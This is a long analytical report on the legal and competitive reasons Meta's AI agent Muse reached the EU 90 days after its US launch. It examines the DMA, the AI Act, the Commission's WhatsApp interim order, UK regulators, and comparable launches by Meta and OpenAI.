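When Muse reached the EU, the Commission had not designated it under the DMA, so most of that law's duties did not apply to it. One duty still affected Muse because it limits what Meta may do with data from designated services, including Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta also had to comply with the AI Act and with ordinary competition law, which the Commission had used in June 2026 to make Meta reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants.

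### How a service comes under the DMA

The European Commission explains in its questions and answers for citizens that the DMA applies to a gatekeeper only for the core platform services it has been designated for.

The DMA can apply to ten types of service listed in Article 2, including social networks, search engines, messaging services, web browsers and virtual assistants. The law defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests, tasks or questions and, based on those, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. The definition dates from 2022, when the best-known assistants were Siri and Alexa, but it fits Muse well.

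Belonging to a listed type is not enough. The company must also have a significant impact on the EU market, the service must be an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and the company's position must be secure and lasting. Those conditions are vague, so Article 3(2) attaches figures to them. The Commission presumes that they are met if:

- the company had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states;
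- the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year;
- the service reached both of those user figures in each of the last three financial years.

Meta meets the first test easily. Muse could not meet the others, because it had no official users in the EU before 7 December 2026. Even if 45 million Europeans had signed up that month, the three-year rule would have delayed the presumption until early 2030.

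It is also unclear who would count as a business user of an agent. A supermarket that sets up a connector for Muse probably would, but a restaurant whose booking page Muse opens in its browser may not know that Muse used the page.

A company whose service reaches the thresholds has two months to tell the Commission. Apple did so for its advertising service on 27 November 2025, according to a European Commission report. The Commission can also designate a service below the thresholds after a market investigation, which it aims to finish within a year. It designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services this way in the same week that Muse launched in the EU, according to *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* (Stanciuc, 2026). A fast-growing Muse could therefore become a core platform service well before 2030.

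### The June 2026 court ruling

In 2023 Meta presented Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Marketplace, its advertising business, a dating service and a gaming service to the Commission as a single social network, according to the General Court's *Meta Platforms v Commission* (2026). The Commission disagreed and designated six separate services, which Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop* lists as Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp, Marketplace and Meta Ads. Meta challenged the designations of Messenger and Marketplace in court.

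On 3 June 2026 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld the designation of Messenger and annulled that of Marketplace. *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains the annulment. At the end of July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta had limited how many listings each user could publish on Marketplace, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to tell businesses from private sellers. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years without accounting for this change, and did not properly explain why Marketplace still connected businesses with consumers.

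Meta gained little from this in practice. The Commission had already removed Marketplace from the list in April 2025 because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. A Commission spokesperson called the judgment's effect limited, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026), and Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026) described it as largely procedural. The ruling also did not affect the €200 million fine Meta received under the DMA in 2025, which concerned a different decision.

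The part about Messenger is more useful for understanding Muse. The court treated Messenger as distinct from Facebook because it has its own apps, people can use it without the social network, and Meta promotes separate tools for businesses that use it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* concludes from the ruling that the Commission must analyse each service individually.

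Muse also has its own app and website, so the same reasoning would probably make it a separate service. Muse would then not inherit the duties attached to Instagram, which helps Meta. But when Muse reads something from Instagram, data would pass from one Meta service to another, and the DMA has a rule about that.

### Consent for moving data between Meta's services

Article 5(2) of the DMA prohibits a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a core platform service with personal data from its other services or from other companies. It also prohibits "cross-use", which means using data from a core platform service in another service that the gatekeeper provides separately, or the other way round. A gatekeeper may do these things only if it has offered the user a specific choice and the user has consented.

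The DMA uses the GDPR's standard for consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. But Meta cannot rely on contract or legitimate interests instead, as it might under the GDPR, because Article 5(2) of the DMA allows only narrow exceptions, such as a legal obligation. If Clara refuses, Meta cannot ask her again for the same purpose within a year.

The rule depends on where the data comes from, so it can apply to Muse even though Muse is not designated. Clara, for example, has saved a lasagne recipe on Instagram and asks Muse, in its own app, to turn it into a shopping list:

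1. Clara saves the recipe, and Instagram records that she did. The data stays in Instagram, so Article 5(2) does not require consent.
2. She sets up the connector between Instagram and Muse. Meta should ask for her consent here, before any data moves.
3. Muse looks through her saved posts and finds the lasagne. **This is the step that needs consent**, because Meta is now using personal data from a core platform service in another of its services.
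4. Muse checks its notes, sees that Jonas is coming to dinner and has coeliac disease, and changes the pasta to a gluten-free kind. It has now combined Clara's Instagram data with other data, which her consent must also cover.
5. Muse writes the list. This needs no further consent under the DMA, though Muse would still ask before buying anything.

If Instagram then showed Clara more cookery videos because of her list, data would flow in the other direction, and Meta would need consent for that too.

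The recipe may be a public post by a professional cook, but the record that Clara saved it is her personal data. If she copied the text into Muse, Article 5(2) would probably not apply, because she would be moving it herself.

A well-designed connector could satisfy the rule. According to GeekRadar, the EU version of Muse separates three decisions: what Muse may read, whether Meta may use conversations to improve its models, and whether Muse may send a particular email or make a purchase. That separation is close to the specific choice the DMA requires. Clara's choice also has to be free, so she must be able to refuse the Instagram connector and still have Muse work properly with everything else.

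It is less clear how Article 5(2) applies to model training. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court provisionally found that pooling many people's posts as training data did not amount to combining them, because Meta was not linking a particular person's data across services. That reasoning would not cover the shopping list, since Muse is useful to Clara only if it links her Instagram data with the other data it has about her.

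### The €200 million fine

In November 2023 Meta gave EU users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between letting it combine their data for personalised advertising and paying a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements. On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that this "consent or pay" model breached Article 5(2) and fined Meta €200 million.

Munch (2025) sets out the Commission's objections in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. Meta did not offer users an option that used less of their data but was otherwise equivalent to the personalised service, and users could not freely consent to Meta combining their data. The breach lasted from March 2024, when the duties became binding on Meta, to November 2024, when Meta introduced a free version that it said used less data. The Commission was still assessing that version when it imposed the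 fine. Meta challenged the decision in court.

The dispute over the newer version ended when Meta agreed to let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, published on 8 December 2025. Meta was to introduce the choice in January 2026, and the Commission would then collect evidence on how it worked.

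This case was about advertising, and Meta promised to keep Muse's conversations away from its advertising systems. But the same article also covers the recipe, and the Commission had shown that it would examine how Meta words a choice and what happens to people who say no. Meta's lawyers therefore had good reason to look closely at the Instagram connector before its European launch.

Article 5(2) does not by itself explain why Meta delayed the whole of Muse in the EU. Meta could have launched it in September without the Instagram and Facebook connectors and let people use it with their email and calendars. Article 5(2) would explain the delay only if Meta thought such a version was not worth launching or had trouble separating Muse from its other services. Meta has not said that either was the case.

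### What the Commission said about Muse

On 30 November the Commission said that Meta had informed it of the coming launch and that Muse was not currently designated as a core platform service, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *Metas AI-agent Muse har dykt upp i appbutiker i EU* (2026). Sina's *Meta旗下AI智能体应用Muse登陆欧盟地区App Store* (2026) gives the same account in Chinese, but both reports rely on the technology site MacRumors, so the second is not independent confirmation.

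The DMA has no approval step for new products, and the Commission did not say that it had cleared Muse. Gatekeepers have to report planned takeovers of other digital companies, but not products they have built themselves. They can ask the Commission whether the way they comply with some DMA duties is good enough, but the Commission can decline to answer, and the procedure does not cover Article 5.

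Meta may have informed the Commission simply because the two talk regularly. The Commission monitors gatekeepers through its "regulatory dialogue", and a large new Meta product that reads Instagram data would be an obvious subject. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) reported on launch day that discussions about Meta's wider compliance with European rules were continuing. Meta evidently did not wait for all of them to finish. It is unclear from the article when the contact about Muse began, or whether the Commission asked for any changes.

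### The WhatsApp case

The Commission's other dispute with Meta was directly about AI assistants. Businesses can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which an airline can use to answer passengers' questions, for example. AI companies used it to let people chat with their assistants inside WhatsApp. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, names ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

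On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) states that from 15 January 2026 the only such assistant on WhatsApp was Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI.

On 4 December 2025, before the ban took effect, the Commission opened an investigation under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* points out that this was not a DMA case, even though WhatsApp is a core platform service. The DMA would have been awkward to use because its Article 6(12), which requires gatekeepers to give businesses fair access to app stores, search engines and social networks, does not mention messaging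 services. In *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, the law firm Macfarlanes criticises the DMA more broadly, describing its rulebook as static and apparently ill-equipped for competition problems in AI markets.

Article 102 is more flexible, but investigations under it have no deadline and often take years. A small AI company that loses access to its users may not last that long. The Commission can therefore order interim measures if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The order against Meta was only the second such order under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

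In February 2026 the Commission warned Meta that such an order might follow. On 4 March Meta let rival assistants back in for a fee. European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach* quotes Ribera as saying that replacing a ban with pricing that had a similar effect did not change the Commission's preliminary view. In April the Commission extended its objections to cover the new policy.

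On 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free, according to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case or, Ribera said, until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. Meta said it would appeal, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

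Italy's competition authority opened its own investigation in July 2025, at first because Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp without users asking for it. The authority imposed interim measures over the ban in December, and the Commission left Italy out of its proceedings to avoid duplicating the Italian case.

### Meta's arguments and the Commission's answers

The Commission published the full text of its decision on 20 October, during the wait for Muse. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises three arguments that Meta made and the Commission rejected.

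The Commission called WhatsApp a key entry point to consumers in Europe. Meta argued that rival assistants did not need it, which is partly right, because anyone can use ChatGPT through its own app or website. But the Commission was also concerned with smaller companies and new entrants, which can find users much more cheaply through an app that people already open every day. It also noted that Meta had built the interface for other companies and previously let AI providers use it. This matters because withdrawing access that businesses already rely on is easier to challenge than refusing to build something new.

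Meta also argued that technical pressures justified keeping rival assistants out. Long conversations with an assistant could well create more traffic than an airline's replies about lost luggage. That might justify limiting volume, but it is harder to see how it justifies excluding a whole type of product. Ribera said that the order required no new engineering, only a return to what Meta had been doing until January.

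The third argument was that the fees had restored meaningful access. Ribera answered that the fees were too high for competitors to sustain, so they worked like the ban. The order goes further than a price cut would have, because it makes "service messages" free again. These are the replies a business sends after a user has written to it, and they make up almost everything a chatbot sends.

The Commission had not made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law when Muse reached the EU. It had found an infringement at first sight, but its main investigation was still open. Meta's argument about costs could matter more in that investigation, because the order requires WhatsApp to carry its competitors' traffic for free for up to three years.

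### Why this mattered for Muse

The order mentions Meta AI but not Muse, which launched three months later. But Meta intended people to use Muse inside WhatsApp as well. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta said at the EU launch that people could chat with Muse directly in WhatsApp.

That puts Muse close to the centre of the Commission's case. Ribera said Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's vast reach to benefit its own assistant and shut out rivals. An agent could gain even more from that reach than a chatbot. Once Clara has connected her mailbox and calendar to Muse and it has built up months of notes, she has a strong reason not to start again with a competitor. If she finds Muse first because it is already in WhatsApp, a rival that gets access a year later may never be able to persuade her to switch.

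Unlike the DMA, Article 102 has no list of designated services and no three-year threshold. The dominant product in this case is WhatsApp, so the Commission could object from the first day to how Meta promotes Muse there. If Meta had launched Muse in WhatsApp while still keeping out other agents, it would have given the Commission new evidence.

The order restored the old conditions, under which an outside assistant appears in WhatsApp much as a business account does. It did not require Meta to give rival assistants the same treatment as its own. Meta can give Muse a more prominent place in the app, but whether that would be lawful is a separate question, closer to the one the Italian authority first raised about Meta AI.

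The WhatsApp case has the same weakness as the consent rule in explaining the delay. Meta could have launched the Muse app without the WhatsApp version. It had also been under the order since June, so it knew before the American launch what it had to do for rival assistants. Meta's lawyers may have learned little from the full text published in October, since Meta had received the decision months earlier.

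EU competition rules could also help Muse, which competes with Google's AI assistant on Android phones. Stanciuc reports that the Commission has ordered Google to open its Android operating system to rival AI assistants.

### What the AI Act required

The AI Act regulates AI models and the systems built on them. Meta is responsible for both as the provider of the model, Muse Spark, and of the system people use, Muse. Muse Spark is a general-purpose AI model because it can do many different tasks. The main duties relevant to Muse applied in stages.

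| Duty or power | In force for Muse from | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Among other things, no manipulation that leads people into decisions likely to cause significant harm |
| Duties for general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
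| Transparency duties for AI systems (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it |
| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Requests for information, evaluations, restrictions and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The rules began to apply on these dates, all of which had passed when Meta launched Muse in the United States. Meta had to comply once it put the model or the system on the EU market.

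Muse Spark probably falls under the AI Act's stricter duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Meta had already passed that threshold in 2024 with the largest version of Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Meta must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, but it does not need permission to launch, as is also the case under the DMA.

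In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they are meeting their duties. Meta has to show this in some other way, which is less predictable and may bring more questions from the Commission.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI is easy to apply to Clara, who knows she installed an AI agent, but harder to apply to Jonas. Article 50 covers systems meant to interact directly with people, and Jonas receives an invitation written by Muse but sent from Clara's address. If Muse then negotiates the date with him over several emails, he is arguably interacting with it without knowing. Meta could answer that Jonas is really corresponding with Clara because she approves each email, but this argument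 is good only if she reads the drafts rather than approving them by reflex. Clara herself has no duty to tell him, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The line at the bottom of the invitation that would inform Jonas under the GDPR could also satisfy Article 50. Meta's engineers would need an afternoon to add it, so Article 50 is an unlikely reason for a three-month delay. Meta also already offered Meta AI on WhatsApp in the EU, so it had experience running a system there that has to tell people it is AI.

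The AI Act's duties for models are a somewhat more plausible explanation for the delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce them 37 days before the American launch, and Meta might have wanted its documentation and risk assessments in order before putting Muse Spark into an agent for Europeans. But this is speculation based on the timing, and neither Meta nor the Commission is known to have linked the AI Act to the delay. Techkoll reports that the Swedish business site Breakit connected Meta's wait with EU rules, but Techkoll's summary does not identify the rules or include any evidence for the connection.

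## What do other launches show about the cause?

Meta has given no known explanation for the 90-day wait, so other launches are among the best evidence of its cause. A law that delayed Muse probably also delayed similar products it covers, and should have had little effect where it does not apply. The British launch, Meta's earlier products and a rival agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each allow only a very rough test of this.

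### The United Kingdom

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the GDPR as national law. Parliament has since loosened parts of it, but Jonas's position under it would be much the same in the UK as in the EU. The DMA, the AI Act and the Commission's order on WhatsApp do not apply in the UK. The country has its own law on large digital platforms, but that law does not automatically ban combining data as the DMA does. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, supervises Meta there instead of the DPC.

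Britons waited 77 days for Muse, even though EU-only rules did not apply to the British launch. If the EU would otherwise have got Muse on the same day as Britain, those rules account for at most 13 days of the EU's wait.

EU-only law could still have delayed the EU launch by far more than 13 days. Meta may have been ready to launch in the EU in October, with only the DMA in the way, while it was still signing up supermarkets in Britain. The two launches would then have fallen close together by chance. Or Meta may have built a single European version with the EU's rules in mind and made Britain wait for it, in which case EU law delayed the British launch too. Each explanation needs an extra assumption for which there is no public evidence. It is simpler to suppose that Britain and the EU waited for the same reason, which could be data-protection law or just a late place in Meta's rollout.

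Even the 13 days may have nothing to do with law, because Meta had British retailers ready for Black Friday but no comparable list of shops in the EU.

British regulators were working on AI agents during the wait. On 8 October the ICO announced that it had secured changes in how ten AI developers handle personal data, as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Meta and OpenAI were among the ten, according to Heaton (2026) in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* The changes, some of them still promises, included clearer explanations of how the companies use personal information to train models and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO accepted that some problems remained unsolved, such as how to remove someone's details from a model already trained on them.

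The ICO also asked for evidence on agents, with a deadline of 20 November, and contacted several developers after reports that agents had got round safeguards. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

Three other regulators were involved through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law. On 30 October all four regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about what they expected of companies launching such products (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that "engagement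 has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The passage names no company.

Meta launched Muse in Britain eight days after that letter. In a statement the same day, the ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, wrote that the regulator had been clear with Meta before the launch about the company's legal responsibilities, in particular that users and the wider public must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data. He said he expected companies to build privacy into consumer agents from the outset, and that any organisation developing or deploying an agent is responsible for complying with the law.

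Meta had also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology, users' experience and their feedback as Muse develops. The scheme covers the period after the launch, and Arnold did not say that the ICO had approved Muse or asked Meta to delay it. The statement therefore shows that Meta and the regulator were in contact before the launch, but not that this contact delayed it.

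According to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), the CMA's talks with Meta began weeks before the launch and led Meta to make its terms fairer for consumers. The CMA did not identify which clauses changed. In *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, Bambridge (2026) compared the British and American terms for Politico and found that the British ones protect consumers far more, so Meta is liable for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain. Some of that difference may reflect British consumer law, which already requires companies to provide services with reasonable care and skill. Negotiating new terms may have taken some weeks, but it is unlikely to explain all 77 days.

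#### The test that Meta declined

The FCA was less satisfied. Its head of innovation, Colin Payne, said on launch day that Meta had declined to test Muse jointly with the regulator beforehand, according to *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article based on reporting by Wired. The FCA had offered its own test environment. It wanted to see how Muse behaves with ordinary consumers, especially when making payments, and was concerned that people who know little about the technology might not realise what their instructions could lead to.

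Payne said that such a test normally takes weeks or months to prepare, and that Meta had told the FCA about its plans only in October. Meta replied that its dialogue with the regulators concerned had been constructive and that it intended to keep working with them. In Stenlund's account, Meta did not say in its reply why it had declined the test.

The FCA also warned on launch day that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company from financial regulation if its agent gives financial advice or provides payment services, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers social media platforms as well as financial firms. The warning did not name Meta, but Meta had already removed some of the functions most likely to cause trouble. The American version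 of Muse could read bank statements and see a user's balances, investments and mortgage, but the British version at first could not, according to Faisal's *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (2026). Meta said it would connect Muse to British banks only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed.

When the FCA wanted more time, Meta removed the banking features and launched in Britain anyway. If Meta had treated the EU the same way, it would have launched there early too, with training on private messages switched off and perhaps without the Instagram connector. At least two explanations are possible for why it didn't. The DPC may have had more influence than the FCA, whose authority over Muse was probably limited once the agent could not access bank accounts. Or Meta may not have been ready to launch in the EU in September, whatever the regulators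 thought.

The timing somewhat supports the second explanation. If Meta first told the FCA about its plans in October, it was probably not waiting in September for the FCA to agree to a British launch. But Meta may have approached the ICO earlier, and the ICO has not said when their talks began.

### Threads and Meta AI

Meta had kept products out of the EU before, and in at least two cases it gave a reason.

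Threads, Meta's text-based social network, opened in the United States, Britain and about 100 other countries in early July 2023. EU users got it on 14 December, 162 days after the American launch. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, attributed the delay to the difficulty of complying with laws due to take effect the following year, which commentators took to mean the DMA. That made sense because Threads was built on Instagram accounts, and the DMA restricts combining data across a gatekeeper's services. When Threads arrived in the EU, users there could browse it without creating a profile. Britain had Threads from the start, as one would expect if an EU-only law was the obstacle, but waited almost as long as the EU for Muse.

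The launch of Meta AI, the company's chatbot, is closer to that of Muse because the dispute was about personal data. Meta first released Meta AI in the United States in September 2023. In March 2024 it told the DPC that it planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram across the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA). According to the DPC (2025), the regulator raised a number of problems with the plan, and Meta said in June that it would pause the training.

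In a blog post on 14 June 2024, Meta called the DPC's request "a step backwards for European innovation". It wrote that without local information it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience" and therefore could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being.

In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. The EDPB gave it in December, and Meta revised its plans in response. But Meta launched the chatbot in the EU on 20 March 2025, before it started the training. This reduced version could chat in six European languages but could not generate images. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. It also said the launch had taken longer than it would have liked, and blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system".

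In June 2024 Meta had presented training on Europeans' posts as necessary for a good product, but nine months later it released the chatbot without that training. Local data might have improved the chatbot, but Meta was able to launch without it. So even when Meta names a cause, it may leave out the part its own choices played. The episode also shows that Meta knew how to separate a launch from a dispute over training, which makes it harder to attribute the whole wait for Muse to such a dispute.

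The DPC published its statement on 21 May 2025, six days before Meta planned to begin training. By then Meta had made several changes:

- It had notified users in both 2024 and 2025, and had given them more notice and an explanation of how to make their public posts private.
- It had simplified the form for objecting to the training, made it work inside the apps and throughout Europe, and kept it available for more than a year.
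- It had improved its measures for removing identifying details and filtering both the training data and the model's output.
- It had updated its risk assessments and its written case for relying on legitimate interests.

The DPC also required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these safeguards worked. The plan never included private posts. Everyone whose posts Meta wanted to use had an account, so Meta could notify them and offer them a form. This would have been harder to do for the people in Clara's mailbox.

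Britain complicates the comparison. The ICO had also asked Meta to pause its training in June 2024. Meta resumed its British plans that September, after making changes, and launched Meta AI in Britain in October, about five months before the EU. British and EU law were nearly the same, but the DPC, unlike the ICO, had to get other European authorities to agree. A data-protection dispute can therefore delay a launch much longer in the EU than in Britain.

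| Product | EU wait after the US launch | British lead over the EU | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 162 days | About 5 months | Laws due to take effect in 2024 |
| Meta AI | About 18 months | About 5 months | The DPC's request to delay training, and later Europe's regulatory system |
| Muse | 90 days | 13 days | None known |

The EU's wait for Muse was the shortest of the three, and Britain's lead over the EU was by far the smallest. If Muse had run into a dispute like the one over Meta AI, Britain would probably have got it months before the EU. But after that dispute, Meta knew which documents the DPC would ask for and the DPC had the EDPB's opinion to work from, so the same kind of objection might have taken weeks to resolve in 2026 instead of nearly a year.

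Meta's silence about Muse is only modest evidence against a serious regulatory block. The company had blamed EU rules for both earlier delays, and it had a good reason to do so again in the autumn of 2026, when governments were negotiating changes to the GDPR that would make AI training easier. It could have cited the delay of a flagship product as an argument for those changes. But Meta may have kept quiet because it was still negotiating with regulators. It made its 2024 complaint after the DPC had already asked it to stop, whereas a public quarrel during talks could have made an agreement harder to reach.

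Two earlier products are also a small sample, and both were chosen because they came late, so they don't show how often Meta launches products in the EU on time.

### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI's Dots agents are the closest rival product. Like Muse, each works on its own computer in the cloud, learns what the user prefers and can offer help without being asked. OpenAI introduced them on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Muse, to customers on two of its more expensive plans. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reported that companies on the Business Premium plan could use Dots everywhere, but that individual Pro subscribers could not use them in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and that OpenAI had not announced when they could.

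OpenAI ended that restriction on 2 December. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Dots were coming to all three areas and to subscribers worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan. WinFuture's *ChatGPT Dots* (2026) reported the end of the regional block for German readers, and Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) covered the British launch the same day. European consumers had waited 64 days. Muse followed five days later, and Lellouche (2026), in *Meta lance Muse en France*, remarked that the two French launches were close together.

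OpenAI held back Dots in the EEA, Britain and Switzerland, but the DMA does not apply in Britain or Switzerland. OpenAI is also not bound by Meta's duties over Instagram data or the order to readmit rivals to WhatsApp. Dots therefore came late without Meta's particular competition problems, which makes those problems seem less necessary to explain Muse's delay. The EEA, Britain and Switzerland have similar data-protection laws, but American software companies also commonly treat them as one sales region, so OpenAI may have grouped them together out of habit.

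The exception for businesses is better evidence of the cause. If European companies could use Dots in September, the software already worked in Europe. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply whether the customer is a company or a private person, so they are unlikely to explain why only private users had to wait. The difference does matter under the GDPR. An employer that gives its staff an agent usually decides what the agent may do with personal data, and has most of the legal responsibility for it. A private user like Clara has no such duties, so more of them fall on the company that runs the agent. OpenAI also trains on consumers' conversations by default, but not on those of business customers.

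Dots therefore came late for the customers whose data raised the harder GDPR questions for OpenAI. This is the strongest evidence for a data-protection cause in the three comparisons, although it concerns a different company. Consumer-protection law also distinguishes private users from businesses, so data protection is not the only legal explanation.

A shortage of computing power is another possible cause. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI cited improved efficiency when it opened Dots, which need a lot of computing, to a cheaper plan. A shortage would explain why Plus subscribers had to wait everywhere, including in the United States. It explains less well why a Pro subscriber in Lyon had to wait when one in Boston did not, unless OpenAI was limiting demand by leaving out whole regions. Meta could have had a similar reason to add countries slowly,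 since it gives every Muse user a virtual computer and charges nothing for the basic version, but it has not said so.

OpenAI also left purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which remained limited to American users, out of its European version, according to Schock (2026) in *OpenAI Dots*. Meta had similarly left bank connections out of its British version. Both companies were evidently willing to launch an incomplete agent, so a problem with one feature is not enough to explain why they held back the whole product.

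Other consumer agents also came late to Europe. Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October, but *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that European consumers still could not use it on 3 December. This is weak evidence about the cause, because companies often restrict previews for reasons unrelated to law. OpenAI's earlier agents are better examples. Operator, which carried out tasks in a web browser, opened to Americans in January 2025 and to users in Britain and several other countries a month later, but not yet to the EU. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, was unavailable in the EEA and Switzerland when it launched that July. Agents were therefore already arriving late in the EU before the DPC's talks with technology companies in late 2026.

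#### Two launches in five days

The DPC supervises both Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI launched two days before the DPC's December statement on agents, and Meta launched after it. If the DPC had been settling the same questions with several companies at once, their products would probably have arrived at about the same time. OpenAI's launch before the statement is consistent with this, because a company could have given the DPC its commitments before the statement came out.

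The dates alone are weak evidence, though. If each company had picked a day at random in the last three months of 2026, the launches would have fallen within five days of each other about one time in nine. The real chance of a coincidence was higher, because both companies had a reason to launch before Christmas. They were also competing, so Meta could have adjusted its exact launch day in response to OpenAI. Its decision to launch was not a response to OpenAI, because the Commission had already confirmed on 30 November that Muse was coming.

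The timing in Britain is again hard to explain, because OpenAI opened Dots there on the same day as in the EU. If the talks in Dublin determined that date, OpenAI made British users wait for the DPC, which has no authority over them. Meta did not make them wait, although it was dealing with the same two regulators.

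## What did EU users get on 7 December, and had the wait changed it?

EU users got largely the same agent that Americans had been using for three months, on largely the same terms. The one documented difference in terms was that Meta promised EU users it would not train its models on their private messages. Its American launch post had contained no such promise.

The EU version was for adults and ran on iPhones, Android phones and the web. People could also talk to Muse in WhatsApp, and GeekRadar reports that it remembers preferences there that it learned in the app. Meta offered a free tier and paid plans but gave no prices for individual countries. It said Muse would come to its AI glasses in the EU in the following months. *Muse débarque en France* (Cattafesta, 2026) reports that in France the app was in French and required a Meta account, so even people who had never used Facebook or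 Instagram had to register with Meta.

Europeans got a somewhat fuller product because of the wait. In September, Meta had launched Muse for phones, the web and WhatsApp. By December, French users could also install an Apple Watch version and a Mac program that works with the computer's files and applications. These additions look like three months of ordinary development, and nothing suggests that Meta made them for Europe.

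### What Americans had and Europeans did not

The clearest gap was in local services. Meta said the EU version combined global services with local partners but did not name the partners, and Faisal describes the shopping and travel partners as still to come. A user in Lyon could ask Muse to open a French supermarket's website in its browser, but that is slower than using a connector and can fail when the supermarket redesigns a page or blocks automated visitors.

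Payments may also have differed. At the American launch, Meta announced that purchases made through Link came with free cover for damaged or lost items, refunds when a price dropped, and free returns on eligible goods. It is unclear whether Europeans got the same benefits. They needed them less, because EU law already lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days and makes the seller responsible for faulty goods, though it does not require a refund if the price later drops.

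It is less clear whether EU users could connect their banks, as Americans could. Cattafesta mentions finding forgotten subscriptions in bank statements as one use of Muse, but a user could do that by uploading a statement. EU payments law generally requires a company to register before it retrieves account information online for customers, so Meta may have had the same reason to leave out bank connections as it had in Britain.

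| | United States, September 2026 | EU, 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 |
| Price | Free tier, or $20 or $100 a month | Free tier and paid plans, no country prices in the announcement |
| AI glasses | "Coming soon" | In the following months |
| Training on conversations | On by default, users can opt out | On by default, users can opt out |
| Training on private messages | No exclusion in the launch post | Excluded |
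| Use of conversations for advertising | Meta promised not to | Meta promised not to |

### The training setting and the advertising promise

EU users who did not want Meta to train on their conversations had to switch the setting off under "Data controls", according to GeekRadar. American users also had to opt out, so European law had not changed the default.

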